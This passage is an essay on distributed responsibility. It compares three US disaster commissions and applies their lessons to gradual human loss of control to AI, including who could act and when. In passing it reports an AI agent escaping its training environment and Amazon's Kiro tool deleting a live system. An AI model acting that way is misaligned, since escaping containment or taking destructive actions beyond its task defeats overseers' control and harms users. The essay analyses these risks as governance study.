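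The theories of culpable ignorance require somewhat different evidence. A volitionist would look for evidence that someone believed they should investigate but did not do so. Someone applying Arpaly's view could compare how a board treated different risks. If the board spent six months checking whether the system might lose it money, and no time on what the system might do to everyone else, that showed what it cared about, even if nobody wrote down a doubt. An email asking the engineers not to put their estimate in writing would count as evidence on both views, because it would show that the sender had thought of the danger.

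## What three disaster inquiries found when they asked who decided what

After a disaster, an official inquiry often has the job of finding such emails and questioning the people who sent them. Some inquiries also say who made which mistake, while others deliberately don't. In 2014 Thompson compared three American commissions to see how much an inquiry must establish about individuals to help prevent the next disaster. The commissions investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the financial crisis that began in 2007.

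### The 9/11 attacks

Congress and President George W. Bush created the first commission, the 9/11 Commission, by law in November 2002 to investigate the facts and circumstances of the attacks. According to the *Preface* to its report, elected leaders chose five Republicans and five Democrats, who interviewed more than 1,200 people and reviewed 2.5 million pages of documents. They published the report in July 2004 without dissent.

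The commissioners wrote that their aim had "not been to assign individual blame". Presenting the report in *Release of 9/11 Commission Report*, the commission's chair and vice chair, Kean and Hamilton (2004), said that no single individual was responsible for the government's failure, but that this absolved nobody and everyone who had held a senior position at the time bore some responsibility. This comes close to the collective model that Thompson rejected in 1980, because it treats an official who ignored a warning the same as one who passed it on.

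Thompson quotes one of the two later giving a more political reason. He said a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart", and that if the report had contained a paragraph criticising Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, the *New York Times* would have written about nothing else. Kean and Hamilton also gave a non-political reason. In a passage from their book that 911plus reproduces, they say they couldn't draw a straight line from any one official's decision to the attacks, and that the report describes what the top officials did so readers can judge for themselves.

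Thompson accepts that the commissioners meant well, but thinks their silence made the report less useful. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser, had regular access to the president under Bill Clinton and less under Bush. He accused Rice of not taking the threat seriously. If he was right about her, the lesson is about how national security advisers should do their job, but if the problem was that the new administration had lowered his office's rank, the lesson is to restore it. Reformers can't tell which problem to fix if an inquiry won't examine what Rice decided and what else she could have done.

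The 9/11 Commission's report is less evasive than Thompson's criticism suggests. Its chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* reconstructs how the CIA lost track of two future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. CIA officers were tracking them in January 2000 when they flew from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok and disappeared. Nobody asked the FBI or the immigration service to look out for them, and on 15 January they landed in Los Angeles.

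The commissioners asked whose job it had been to manage the case. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, said that everyone involved was responsible. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit said he hadn't thought it was his job to direct what others did. Something similar had happened in December 1998, when George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo, "We are at war," and said he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials believed they were already doing all they could, so they thought Tenet meant the other agencies.

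These passages name people and report their excuses, which is much of what Thompson asks for. In 2017 he acknowledged that the commission had criticised Tenet pointedly and that a close reader can work out who held many of the other posts. But in its list of ten missed opportunities, the commission mostly blames "the CIA" or "the FBI". A reader told that the CIA failed to put a man on a watchlist still doesn't know which post there to change.

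The commissioners also had good reasons to be careful. They warned that a signal looks clear only after people know which disaster it pointed to. They doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough to prevent the attacks, and Clarke admitted that his own advice wouldn't have prevented them either, even if the government had followed it immediately.

They did find one period when the same agencies had worked well together. In the last weeks of 1999, the FBI shared far more information than usual, and warnings reached local police and airport managers. People were already nervous about millennium computer failures, and the arrest of a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border was widely reported. This makes it harder to blame the agencies' structure for everything, since officials shared information within it when they were worried enough.

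Kean and Hamilton said that when they asked who was in charge of counterterrorism, the answer was too often "no one". The commission therefore recommended a national counterterrorism centre and a national intelligence director. Thompson objects that the commission often failed to say who should carry out its reforms, and says that Congress ignored many of them and weakened others. The new director never got the power over budgets and staff that the job required. The commissioners had described the same weakness in Tenet's position, as he had to direct agencies whose budgets he didn't control. Even so, much of their advice seems to have had some effect, since a timeline published by KQ2 counts only nine of the 41 recommendations as unfulfilled in 2011.

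### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

In April 2010 an oil rig exploded while its crew was finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. A month later President Obama appointed a seven-member commission to find the causes and recommend how to make drilling safer. Its co-chairs were Bob Graham, a Democrat and former senator, and William Reilly, a Republican who had run the Environmental Protection Agency. Most of the others were researchers or heads of non-political institutions. Thompson considers this commission the most independent and expert of the three, but it had only six months and could not compel witnesses to testify.

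The Oil Spill Commission traced the explosion to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by three companies: BP, its contractor Halliburton, and Transocean, which owned the rig. *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011) described the main ones to Congress. Engineers had designed the well's cement seal without adequate review. A pressure test then showed that the seal had failed, but workers on the rig read the result as a success. The crew removed heavy drilling mud that would have helped hold back the oil and gas, and missed the first signs of the blowout. When they finally tried to close the well, the equipment didn't work.

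The commissioners looked beyond the few workers who could be blamed for the pressure test. They found that the companies hadn't trained these workers properly and that no regulation specified how to carry out the test or what counted as passing it. They also listed decisions that had increased the danger while potentially saving the companies time. Thompson adds that when the rig exploded, the workers didn't know who was in charge, which fits his theory well.

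The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had conflicting tasks. It sold drilling leases and collected the revenue, but it also issued permits and enforced the safety rules. Graham and Reilly said that, over many years, politicians who wanted the revenue and companies that wanted permits had pushed the agency to put those goals above safety. Some of its officials were also corrupt, but Thompson thinks honest officials in their place would probably have neglected safety too.

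The commission named the companies but mostly didn't single out individuals. It warned that to "point the finger at one bad actor" would give a dangerously incomplete picture and encourage the complacency that had led to the accident. Scientific American's *Safety First* quotes the commission's conclusion that the root causes were "systemic" rather than the result of decisions by rogue officials or managers.

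The commission's main recommendation was to divide the regulator's work among three bodies, one for safety, one for leasing and environmental science, and one for revenue. The head of the safety body would serve a fixed term that didn't end with the president's, and industry fees would pay for the regulation. The commission can't take much credit for the three-way split, because the interior secretary had ordered one on 19 May, three days before Obama announced the commission. The commission also recommended a citizens' advisory council to give formal advice and convey citizens' concerns, but didn't specify what form the council should take.

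### The financial crisis

Of the three inquiries, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had the largest subject and its members agreed the least. Congress created it in 2009 to establish the causes of the crisis, and congressional party leaders appointed all ten members. Six members supported the final report of January 2011, and Hennessey notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed* that Democratic leaders had appointed all six. The four dissenters were all Republicans, according to Courthouse News.

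The six commissioners held many people responsible. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) quotes their view that people, not "Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire", caused the crisis, and that the "captains of finance" and the officials supervising them ignored warnings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* also mention unprepared policymakers, households that borrowed too much, and failures of accountability and ethics "at all levels".

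Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, replied in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that not everything that went wrong had caused the crisis. They wrote, "When everything is important, nothing is," and offered ten essential causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. Thompson thinks their list has the opposite defect, because it consists largely of impersonal forces and includes less about who made which decisions.

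The dispute was partly about what to count as a cause, a problem shared by the NESS test, which also counts a great many people as causes. It was partly political too. Thompson says that Democrats tended to blame Wall Street, while Republicans blamed European economies and the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This simplifies the Republican side. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy, but Hennessey and his two colleagues rejected both that and greed as complete explanations. The commission therefore published three accounts of the crisis. They overlapped more than the quarrel suggested. PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground* reports that the majority and the three dissenters both faulted mortgage lenders.

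The report offered little guidance on reform. Congress had asked the commission to identify causes, not to propose new rules. It had also passed its main financial reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, six months before the commission reported, so even a perfect account of who decided what would have come too late to shape that law.

Thompson singles out the rating agencies to find something a reformer could use, and he rejects their excuse that the banks pressured them. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they didn't like the results. One could name the executives who let the ratings stand, but their successors would face the same pressure as long as the banks chose which agency to hire.

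### Overseers beside and above

Thompson concludes that an inquiry should establish who decided what mainly to find out which jobs need changing. It should first separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's structure. Someone must then make named people responsible for designing that structure. If those people neglect this duty, "we will know whom to blame", even if many others contributed to the next disaster.

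Thompson wants new posts or institutions for oversight, not extra duties for people who are already busy. The overseers should be independent and knowledgeable. These requirements correspond to his criteria for personal responsibility, by which he excuses people who act under compulsion or in ignorance. In his 2017 chapter, he worries more about how to combine independence with knowledge. Overseers learn most about an organisation by working in it for years and from friends there who speak candidly, but someone with many friends there may find it hard to criticise them.

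The citizens' advisory council is Thompson's example of horizontal oversight, in which several bodies work at the same level. It would operate alongside the drilling regulator and give more weight to the people a spill would harm. Experts on drilling mostly come from the same circles as the people they regulate, so even honest ones tend to see things as the industry does. Thompson fills in what the commission left out by borrowing from an earlier federal panel on contaminated government sites. The panel's model was a council of 10 to 20 members, including residents who belonged to no organised group. Officials could attend but not vote, and governments would provide the staff.

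Bodies on the same level can contradict each other or duplicate work. Thompson suggests regular joint meetings and a rule about whose view prevails in a conflict. That rule matters a great deal for a council that can only advise, because a regulator that always prevails can approve the well against the citizens' advice.

Under vertical oversight, one body supervises another. Thompson's example is a proposal that the Senate added to the Dodd–Frank bill but Congress dropped from the final law. Whenever a bank issued a new security backed by mortgages or other assets, an independent board would choose the agency to rate it. The bank would still pay the agency, but it couldn't shop around for a better rating. The board would judge agencies on their past performance and wouldn't rate securities itself.

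Thompson raises two objections to his own solution. The first is that it adds more hands to a problem of too many hands. He answers that the new hands would have no task except oversight and no interests that conflicted with it. This answer is reasonable as long as the new posts stay few and clearly defined. If an agency had separate overseers for safety, ethics and new technology, each could assume that a problem belonged to one of the others, as the intelligence agencies did with Tenet's memo.

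The other objection is that every overseer needs another overseer, without end. Thompson thinks horizontal oversight can avoid this because it needs no higher authority. For vertical oversight, he relies on giving each level a different job, as with the ratings board. That prevents duplication but doesn't quite end the regress, since in his 2014 account the Securities and Exchange Commission would appoint and oversee the board, and Congress oversees the Commission. In practice, the chain can end with voters and journalists if they can see what the overseers did. They could check a ratings board's work if it published which agency it chose for each security and how that security later performed.

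A named overseer also needs enough power to do the job. The intelligence director had too little control over money and staff. If another attack had followed, the public would have known to blame him, but he might have had a good excuse. Creating a post without enough power can even make things worse, because legislators can point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

### How good the evidence is

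Three cases are very few, and Thompson had been developing the theory since 1980 when he chose them. He calls his accounts illustrative sketches rather than conclusive assessments. He mentions other cases that he thinks teach similar lessons, including Hurricane Katrina, the collapse of the energy company Enron and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but these are all disasters too. To learn whether named overseers prevent harm, we would also need to study organisations that failed despite having them and organisations that did well without them.

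Thompson doesn't measure whether harm fell after any of the three inquiries, and the proposals he favours most were barely tried. Congress dropped the ratings board and gave the intelligence director too little authority. Alaska got a citizens' council after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, but Congress didn't pass a law requiring councils in other regions. Comparing Alaska's later safety record with the Gulf's would be a start, but conditions differ so much that the result would be hard to interpret.

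The cases also don't support naming individuals as clearly as one might expect. The oil spill commission, which Thompson rates highest, mostly blamed companies. The majority of the financial crisis commission tried harder to identify culprits, and he finds its work less helpful. The oil spill commission did especially well at describing particular decisions, such as accepting a bad pressure test, and asking why people had made them. That supports his view that investigators need to know who did what, which is the part that matters most for prevention, but it gives much less support to publishing names.

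Thompson attributes the differences between the commissions mainly to their independence and expertise, but their tasks were also very different. The oil spill commission examined one well, three main companies and one principal regulator, while the financial crisis involved thousands of lenders in many countries. Bob Graham helped to lead the oil spill commission, which Thompson admires, and joined the majority on the financial crisis commission, which split, so the members' personal qualities can't explain everything. None of the three inquiries dealt with a harm that built up over decades without any single disaster, as a loss of control to AI might.

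### Investigating without blame

In aviation, by contrast, international rules say that the sole purpose of investigating an accident is to prevent others, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of lawsuits for damages. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and promptly reports it, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes.

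The main argument for this approach is that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. Suppose a pilot almost lands on a taxiway because its lights look like the runway's. If she reports it, the airport can change the lights before another pilot makes the same mistake, but she has a strong reason to say nothing if reporting might end her career. Offshore drilling may have had this problem. Graham and Reilly told Congress that American drilling had the highest reported death rate among five comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

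The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s. Nobody can say how much of that gain came from investigating without blame, because engines, navigation, warning systems and pilot training also improved greatly over those decades. There is better evidence that protection from punishment increases reporting. After Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for aviation in 2001, its air traffic controllers filed many times more reports than the year before. But more reports don't guarantee fewer accidents. Hospitals have adopted similar systems with less clear results, partly because medical errors are much harder to count than plane crashes.

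Air accident investigators disagree with Thompson less than it seems. They establish in great detail who did what, but usually write "the captain" or "the first officer" instead of a name. Thompson likewise wrote in 2017 that reformers have to know which individuals made which decisions, but that this "does not mean that we have to name names". American air investigators also address each recommendation to a particular body and track its response, which Thompson found missing from much of the 9/11 report.

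They differ over people who knowingly put others in danger. A pilot normally shares the danger with her passengers, so the threat of punishment adds little to her reasons for being careful. An executive who skips a test on a rig to save a day's costs isn't on the rig himself, so a rule against blame removes one of his few personal reasons to be careful. The same is true of a regulator who accepts favours from the industry. It therefore seems sensible to protect the worker who misread the pressure test and reports it honestly, but not a manager who knew that the crew lacked training and sent them out anyway.

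Aviation separates investigation from punishment. Safety investigators find out what happened, while regulators can suspend a licence and prosecutors can bring charges, using their own evidence. A political commission could similarly describe what each office-holder decided and leave any punishment to others. This would protect senior officials less well than it protects pilots, though, because a title such as national security adviser identifies the person who held the office.

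## Whether asking who is responsible shows where choice was possible

A commission that describes what each office-holder decided also produces a list of moments when somebody could have decided otherwise. Such a moment is a point of choice if a different decision by an identifiable person or body would have made the outcome less likely. Stories of gradual disempowerment contain few points of choice. They are mostly about incentives, and Christiano doubted that there would be any single point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. Asking who was responsible might correct the impression these stories can easily give that there was never anything to decide, even for a reader with no interest in blame.

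### Turning the conditions of blame into questions

An investigator can turn each condition of blame into a question about a particular date: who made a decision that day, what the decision added to the loss of control, what they knew or could have found out, whether the decision was their own, and what else they could have done without an unreasonable sacrifice. "Competition forced companies to adopt AI" doesn't answer any of these questions, because competition doesn't make decisions. The question about alternatives is the most useful, because the answer has to be an action, and other people can check whether that action was possible.

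Suppose again that the ninety organisations in the delegation case sign over ten years, about forty days apart. An investigator who puts these questions to everyone involved, in date order, might compile this list.

| When | Organisations that have delegated | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | 0 | The manager at the developer | Approve the study that the engineer asked for |
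| Before the first sale | 0 | The head of the regulator | Ask the minister for power to consider total sales |
| Year 1 | 5 | A director who has just signed | Keep a small team in practice |
| Year 4 | 30 | The committee chair in the legislature | Schedule a vote on limiting delegation |
| Year 5 | 40 | The largest hospital association | Invite all the directors to agree on a limit |
| Year 7 | 57 | The bank's director | Wait until somebody has tested whether people can still take decisions back |
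| Year 7 | 59 | The director of the sixtieth organisation | The same as the bank's director |
| Year 8 | 70 | Anyone | Nothing that would restore control |

With each successive choice, acting became harder but the evidence for it became stronger. The study would have delayed the manager by a few weeks, whereas the bank's director would have to turn down savings that 57 other organisations already have. The manager had only one engineer's worry to go on, but by year 7 anyone who read the trade press could see how far delegation had spread.

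Years 4 and 5 look like the best chance to choose differently in this case. Thirty or forty organisations were enough to show a trend, and many of them still employed people who remembered the work. An investigator looking for a culprit would probably start with the manager or the sixtieth director, and might never reach the committee chair or the hospital association.

### The sixtieth signature

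The sixtieth director signs about six and a half years after the first. In one sense her signature is the most important event, since after it people can no longer take back control of their decisions. But she sees the same contract, price and demonstration as the fifty-ninth director, and her customers notice nothing the next morning. An investigator who singled her out would be blaming her for being the sixtieth to sign. If she had refused, the next organisation to sign would have been the sixtieth.

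To recognise the moment, somebody would have had to know how many organisations had delegated and how many could do so before people lost the ability to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would help with the first number, but none that would locate the tipping points. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand the law.

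Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, explain why such measures matter. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop in which somebody senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The regulator in the delegation case can decide and intervene, because it can turn down the next buyer, but it senses only the application on its desk. The paper lists lagging indicators as one way sensing can fail. GDP and customer complaints would lag here, but a count of contracts would not.

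Measuring can create a point of choice where there was none. With a count, the regulator could pause sales at forty, more than two years before the sixtieth signature, and ask a few organisations to work without the system for a month. If they struggled, that would be a reason to stay at forty. The count would also weaken later excuses, because a director who signs a form with "you are the 52nd" printed at the top can't say she had no idea that so many others were doing the same.

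The count would be easy to get wrong, though, because it is hard to say whether AI "mainly" makes a decision when a manager clicks "approve" on everything the system proposes. Medsker and Virmani (2026) suggest in *The accountability vacuum* that real human oversight requires a reviewer who knows why the system proposes an action, has enough time to evaluate it, and has the power, built into the system, to stop it. A regulator could count a decision as human only if it met this standard. Otherwise companies could stay under the limit by hiring a few people to click "approve". Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A hospital whose doctors use AI to check their diagnoses shouldn't count the same as one that has no doctors left.

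AI companies have begun to publish some figures of this kind about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. Such figures could help governments decide whether to slow AI development, but governments would not learn from them how many hospitals have handed admissions over to AI. A developer might be able to work that out from its customer list.

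### People who might resist

The list of choices still leaves out people who neither contributed to the loss nor had any particular job to prevent it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios in general leave out such people. He examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that all their feedback loops make the danger worse. Neither scenario has loops in which job losses lead to strikes, and strikes lead to laws that slow the replacement of workers.

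Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines some twenty years later. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protection against AI. He notes that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. He doubts the result would be the same everywhere, because countries have different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds.

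This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain that they expect resistance to fail because competition displaces the people and organisations that hold out. Jedlička's examples are also better evidence that people resist than that they succeed, and he accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The Gauge Act of 1846 is a more useful example for his case. The British Parliament used it to settle a dispute between railway companies over track width, so one identifiable body made a decision that shaped a whole industry.

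He also concedes that events might follow the gradual path for years or decades before unrest interrupts them, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that even the people taking part in an upheaval often don't see it coming. His argument still gives good reason to doubt any story in which nobody tries to keep control, but it doesn't show that people would succeed.

Suppose the twentieth organisation is a hospital, and its nurses strike when it delegates decisions to AI. The hospital agrees to keep human staff who can do the work. If nurses and clerks elsewhere do the same, enough organisations might keep humans making their decisions. An investigator who looks only for fault would overlook the nurses, because they were not to blame for anything. It would be better to ask first what everyone with something to lose could have done, and then who was at fault.

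Jedlička adds in a footnote that whether AI really caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public holds responsible. If he is right, blame can affect events while they are still happening. People can't do much about "technological progress", but they can picket a developer's office or vote out a minister, at the risk of choosing the wrong target.

### Whether AI companies are in a position to decide

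Executives sometimes say that nobody can decide how far AI goes, because a company that held back would lose to its rivals. Two leading companies have recently given some evidence about this claim.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of the closed environment where the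 company was training it, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The pause is better evidence of choice than the proposal is. A company near the front of the race stopped for a while and is still near the front, so its leaders evidently had some choice. However, they stopped after an obvious incident, and gradual disempowerment may never produce one.

The proposal doesn't commit anyone to much yet. As Constantin notes, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems harsh for an opening offer, but OpenAI gives up nothing until someone sets a numerical limit.

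The number would partly depend on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

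Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies also split text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company released them almost three years apart and made great progress in between through later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would hardly have slowed that progress.

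Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that this one misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

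OpenAI made an offer and a rival answered within the week, much as Collins thinks strangers on a beach should when they see someone drowning. Altman says the companies also agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, which gives them the beginnings of a common procedure. If nothing comes of this, neither company can later claim that nobody proposed a limit. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that nobody decides. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which he says the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. He also wants legislation, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

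All this counts against the claim that no one can decide how capable AI becomes, but it is less relevant to how much people hand over to AI. The hundred organisations could all delegate to a system well below any limit on superintelligence, because choosing suppliers and sorting job applications doesn't require superintelligence. To prevent the loss in the delegation case, somebody would have to limit how organisations use AI, and a score for how well a system predicts text would do little to help.

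### Circularity and hindsight

Someone might object that it is circular to look for points of choice by asking who is to blame. Under the avoidance condition, a director is responsible only if she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the loss. Anyone who concludes that she was responsible must therefore already know that she had such an alternative.

This is true of the verdict, but the investigator was using the questions that lead to it. When he asks the director what else she could have done, he doesn't yet know the answer, and there may have been nothing. He can also use the other conditions for responsibility to decide whom to ask. Records can show who signed and who had read a warning, which might narrow his search from several thousand employees to a few dozen.

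Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person can be to blame without having had an alternative. Someone who agrees might blame the director who gladly signed, even though the owner was ready to replace her if she refused. That verdict can mislead an investigator who wants to know where events could have gone differently, and who should look next at the owner.

The word "reasonable" can also hide choices. If everyone thinks it absurd to expect a company to give up 50 million dollars, the investigator may not list refusal as an option, even though the company could have refused. If a society came to expect less of its organisations, its investigators would find fewer points at which those organisations could have chosen differently. An investigator can reduce this danger by listing every possible option before marking which ones he thinks were reasonable.

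Hindsight has the opposite effect of making investigators see too many turning points. Once they know that the threshold was 60, the engineer's request for a study looks like a clear warning. But suppose the developer's staff raised 200 concerns over those years, about privacy, electricity use, copyright and other issues. The manager couldn't have known which would matter most. The 9/11 Commission similarly warned about signals that look clear only after the disaster.

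One could test this by giving all 200 concerns to experienced managers who don't know the outcome and asking which ones they would pay to study. If most pick the engineer's concern, the manager had a choice he could have recognised. If hardly any do, he could still have changed what happened, but it would be wrong to blame him for missing the chance, and the remedy would be a better way of sorting concerns.

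### Blaming whoever is nearest

People who ask who is responsible for an accident often stop at the person closest to it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". An employee who works next to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Medsker and Virmani give an example from December 2025, when Amazon assigned its AI coding tool Kiro to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their spending. Kiro deleted the live system and started to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the tool once it had started. They also point out that Amazon required two people to approve such changes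 by engineers but had never extended this rule to AI agents.

Amazon's explanation is partly right, since narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage, but it leaves out earlier decisions. Somebody decided how broad an engineer's permissions could be, and somebody could have extended the two-person rule before Kiro went into use. Those were better opportunities to prevent the outage than anything the engineer could have done once Kiro was running.

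The same thing could happen in the delegation case. Suppose each organisation appoints an employee to oversee the system and requires her to approve 400 decisions an hour. After people lose control, her name is on every decision. An investigator who applied all the conditions of blame would clear her, because she had nine seconds for each decision and no power to change the arrangement, and would then ask who had set the pace. But a company under pressure from journalists has a strong incentive to blame her and investigate no further.

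### Looking for leverage instead

If the aim is to prevent a loss of control, one could ignore responsibility and ask who could do the most to prevent it. Suppose a single supplier rents the developer nearly all the computing power its system uses. The supplier has broken no rule and received no warning, and the specialists in the Delphi study expected much less of infrastructure providers than of deployers on this risk. But the supplier could refuse to provide capacity for more than fifty customers. If the developer needed two years to find another supplier, this refusal would gain about eighteen times as much time as one organisation's refusal to sign.

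The table compares what the two approaches would find.

| Who | Responsibility for the loss | Ability to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's manager | Considerable, because he turned down the study | Large before the launch |
| The director of the sixtieth organisation | About the same as other directors who signed late | A delay of forty days |
| The committee chair | Considerable | Large, if the bill would have passed |
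| The supplier of computing power | Slight | A delay of up to two years |
| An insurer of the organisations | Hardly any | Possibly large, because it could insist that they keep trained staff |
| A customer | Hardly any | Hardly any alone |

The insurer would probably never come up in an inquiry into who was at fault, which is a serious weakness of looking only for fault. But the supplier's power is less useful than it seems. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that gradual loss of control is hard to prevent at the source because it results from abilities that people want AI to have. Chin expects much of the work to be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are still met. The supplier can only provide more or less computing power and, unlike a hospital's director, can't tell whether the hospital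 has kept its doctors or dismissed them.

Legitimacy is also a concern, because a supplier that decided which organisations may use AI would hold a great deal of power that no voter gave it. The supplier would do better to tell the regulator how fast demand was growing.

A list of people with leverage also doesn't explain why any of them should use it. The supplier's chief executive could fairly ask why her company should lose money over a danger that others created and profited from. Van de Poel and Sand would answer that a rare ability to deal with a serious problem can oblige someone to take it on, and Young also counts power as a reason to do more. If they are right, leverage can itself create a duty to act, and the two approaches differ much more over who is to blame than over who ought to act.

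It therefore makes sense to look first for who has leverage, and then ask who is responsible to decide what we can fairly demand. The party best able to act doesn't have to be the one that pays. For example, the supplier could hold back capacity, and the developer, which made the profits and turned down the study, could compensate it for the lost business.

### If no inquiry follows

The commissions on the 9/11 attacks, the oil spill and the financial crisis all met in a country whose institutions had survived. After a permanent loss of control, people might still be comfortable enough to hold an inquiry, and historians might work out exactly who signed what, but they could no longer use the findings to change anything important.

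Courts would be little help. Medsker and Virmani describe a Canadian case in which a tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about a bereavement discount. They think the claim succeeded because the harm was distinct, the victim and the cause were easy to identify, and there was a body with the authority to hear the complaint. Gradual disempowerment might have none of these features.

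In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that procedures for contesting AI decisions generally come too late. Institutions spend their money and assign their best analysts to whatever crisis is most visible, so the people who could have examined slower dangers move to other work or leave. By the time the public wants to contest a decision, nobody knows how. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. The simulation assumes the mechanisms Sahoo describes, so it illustrates the argument and is not a forecast.

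Blame also deters less when there will be no inquiry. An oil executive knows that a commission may read her emails after a blowout. An executive who helps to end human control permanently has less to fear, because by then nobody may be able to hold her to account. Fear of having to explain themselves can make people more careful only if others demand the explanation while they can still act on it.

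A legislature could hold an inquiry into responsibility before AI disempowerment occurs. Each year, a committee could ask the developer, several directors, an insurer and a union what they are deciding now, what they know about its effects, what else they could do, and what they would lose by doing it. The witnesses wouldn't yet know the outcome, so hindsight couldn't distort their answers. If a director admitted that nobody at her company could do the work without AI any more, she could still hire someone who can.

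The witnesses could also say that the danger is imaginary, and some might be right, so the committee would sometimes recommend precautions against a loss that was never going to happen. That is easy to accept only while the precautions require few resources, such as counting contracts. Sahoo's argument also suggests that the committee's staff would be among the first cut whenever something more urgent came up. Sahoo therefore proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of bodies that work on prevention.

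In the delegation case, the committee would have to start by year 4 or 5, when the system works well, its customers are happy, and nothing has gone wrong.
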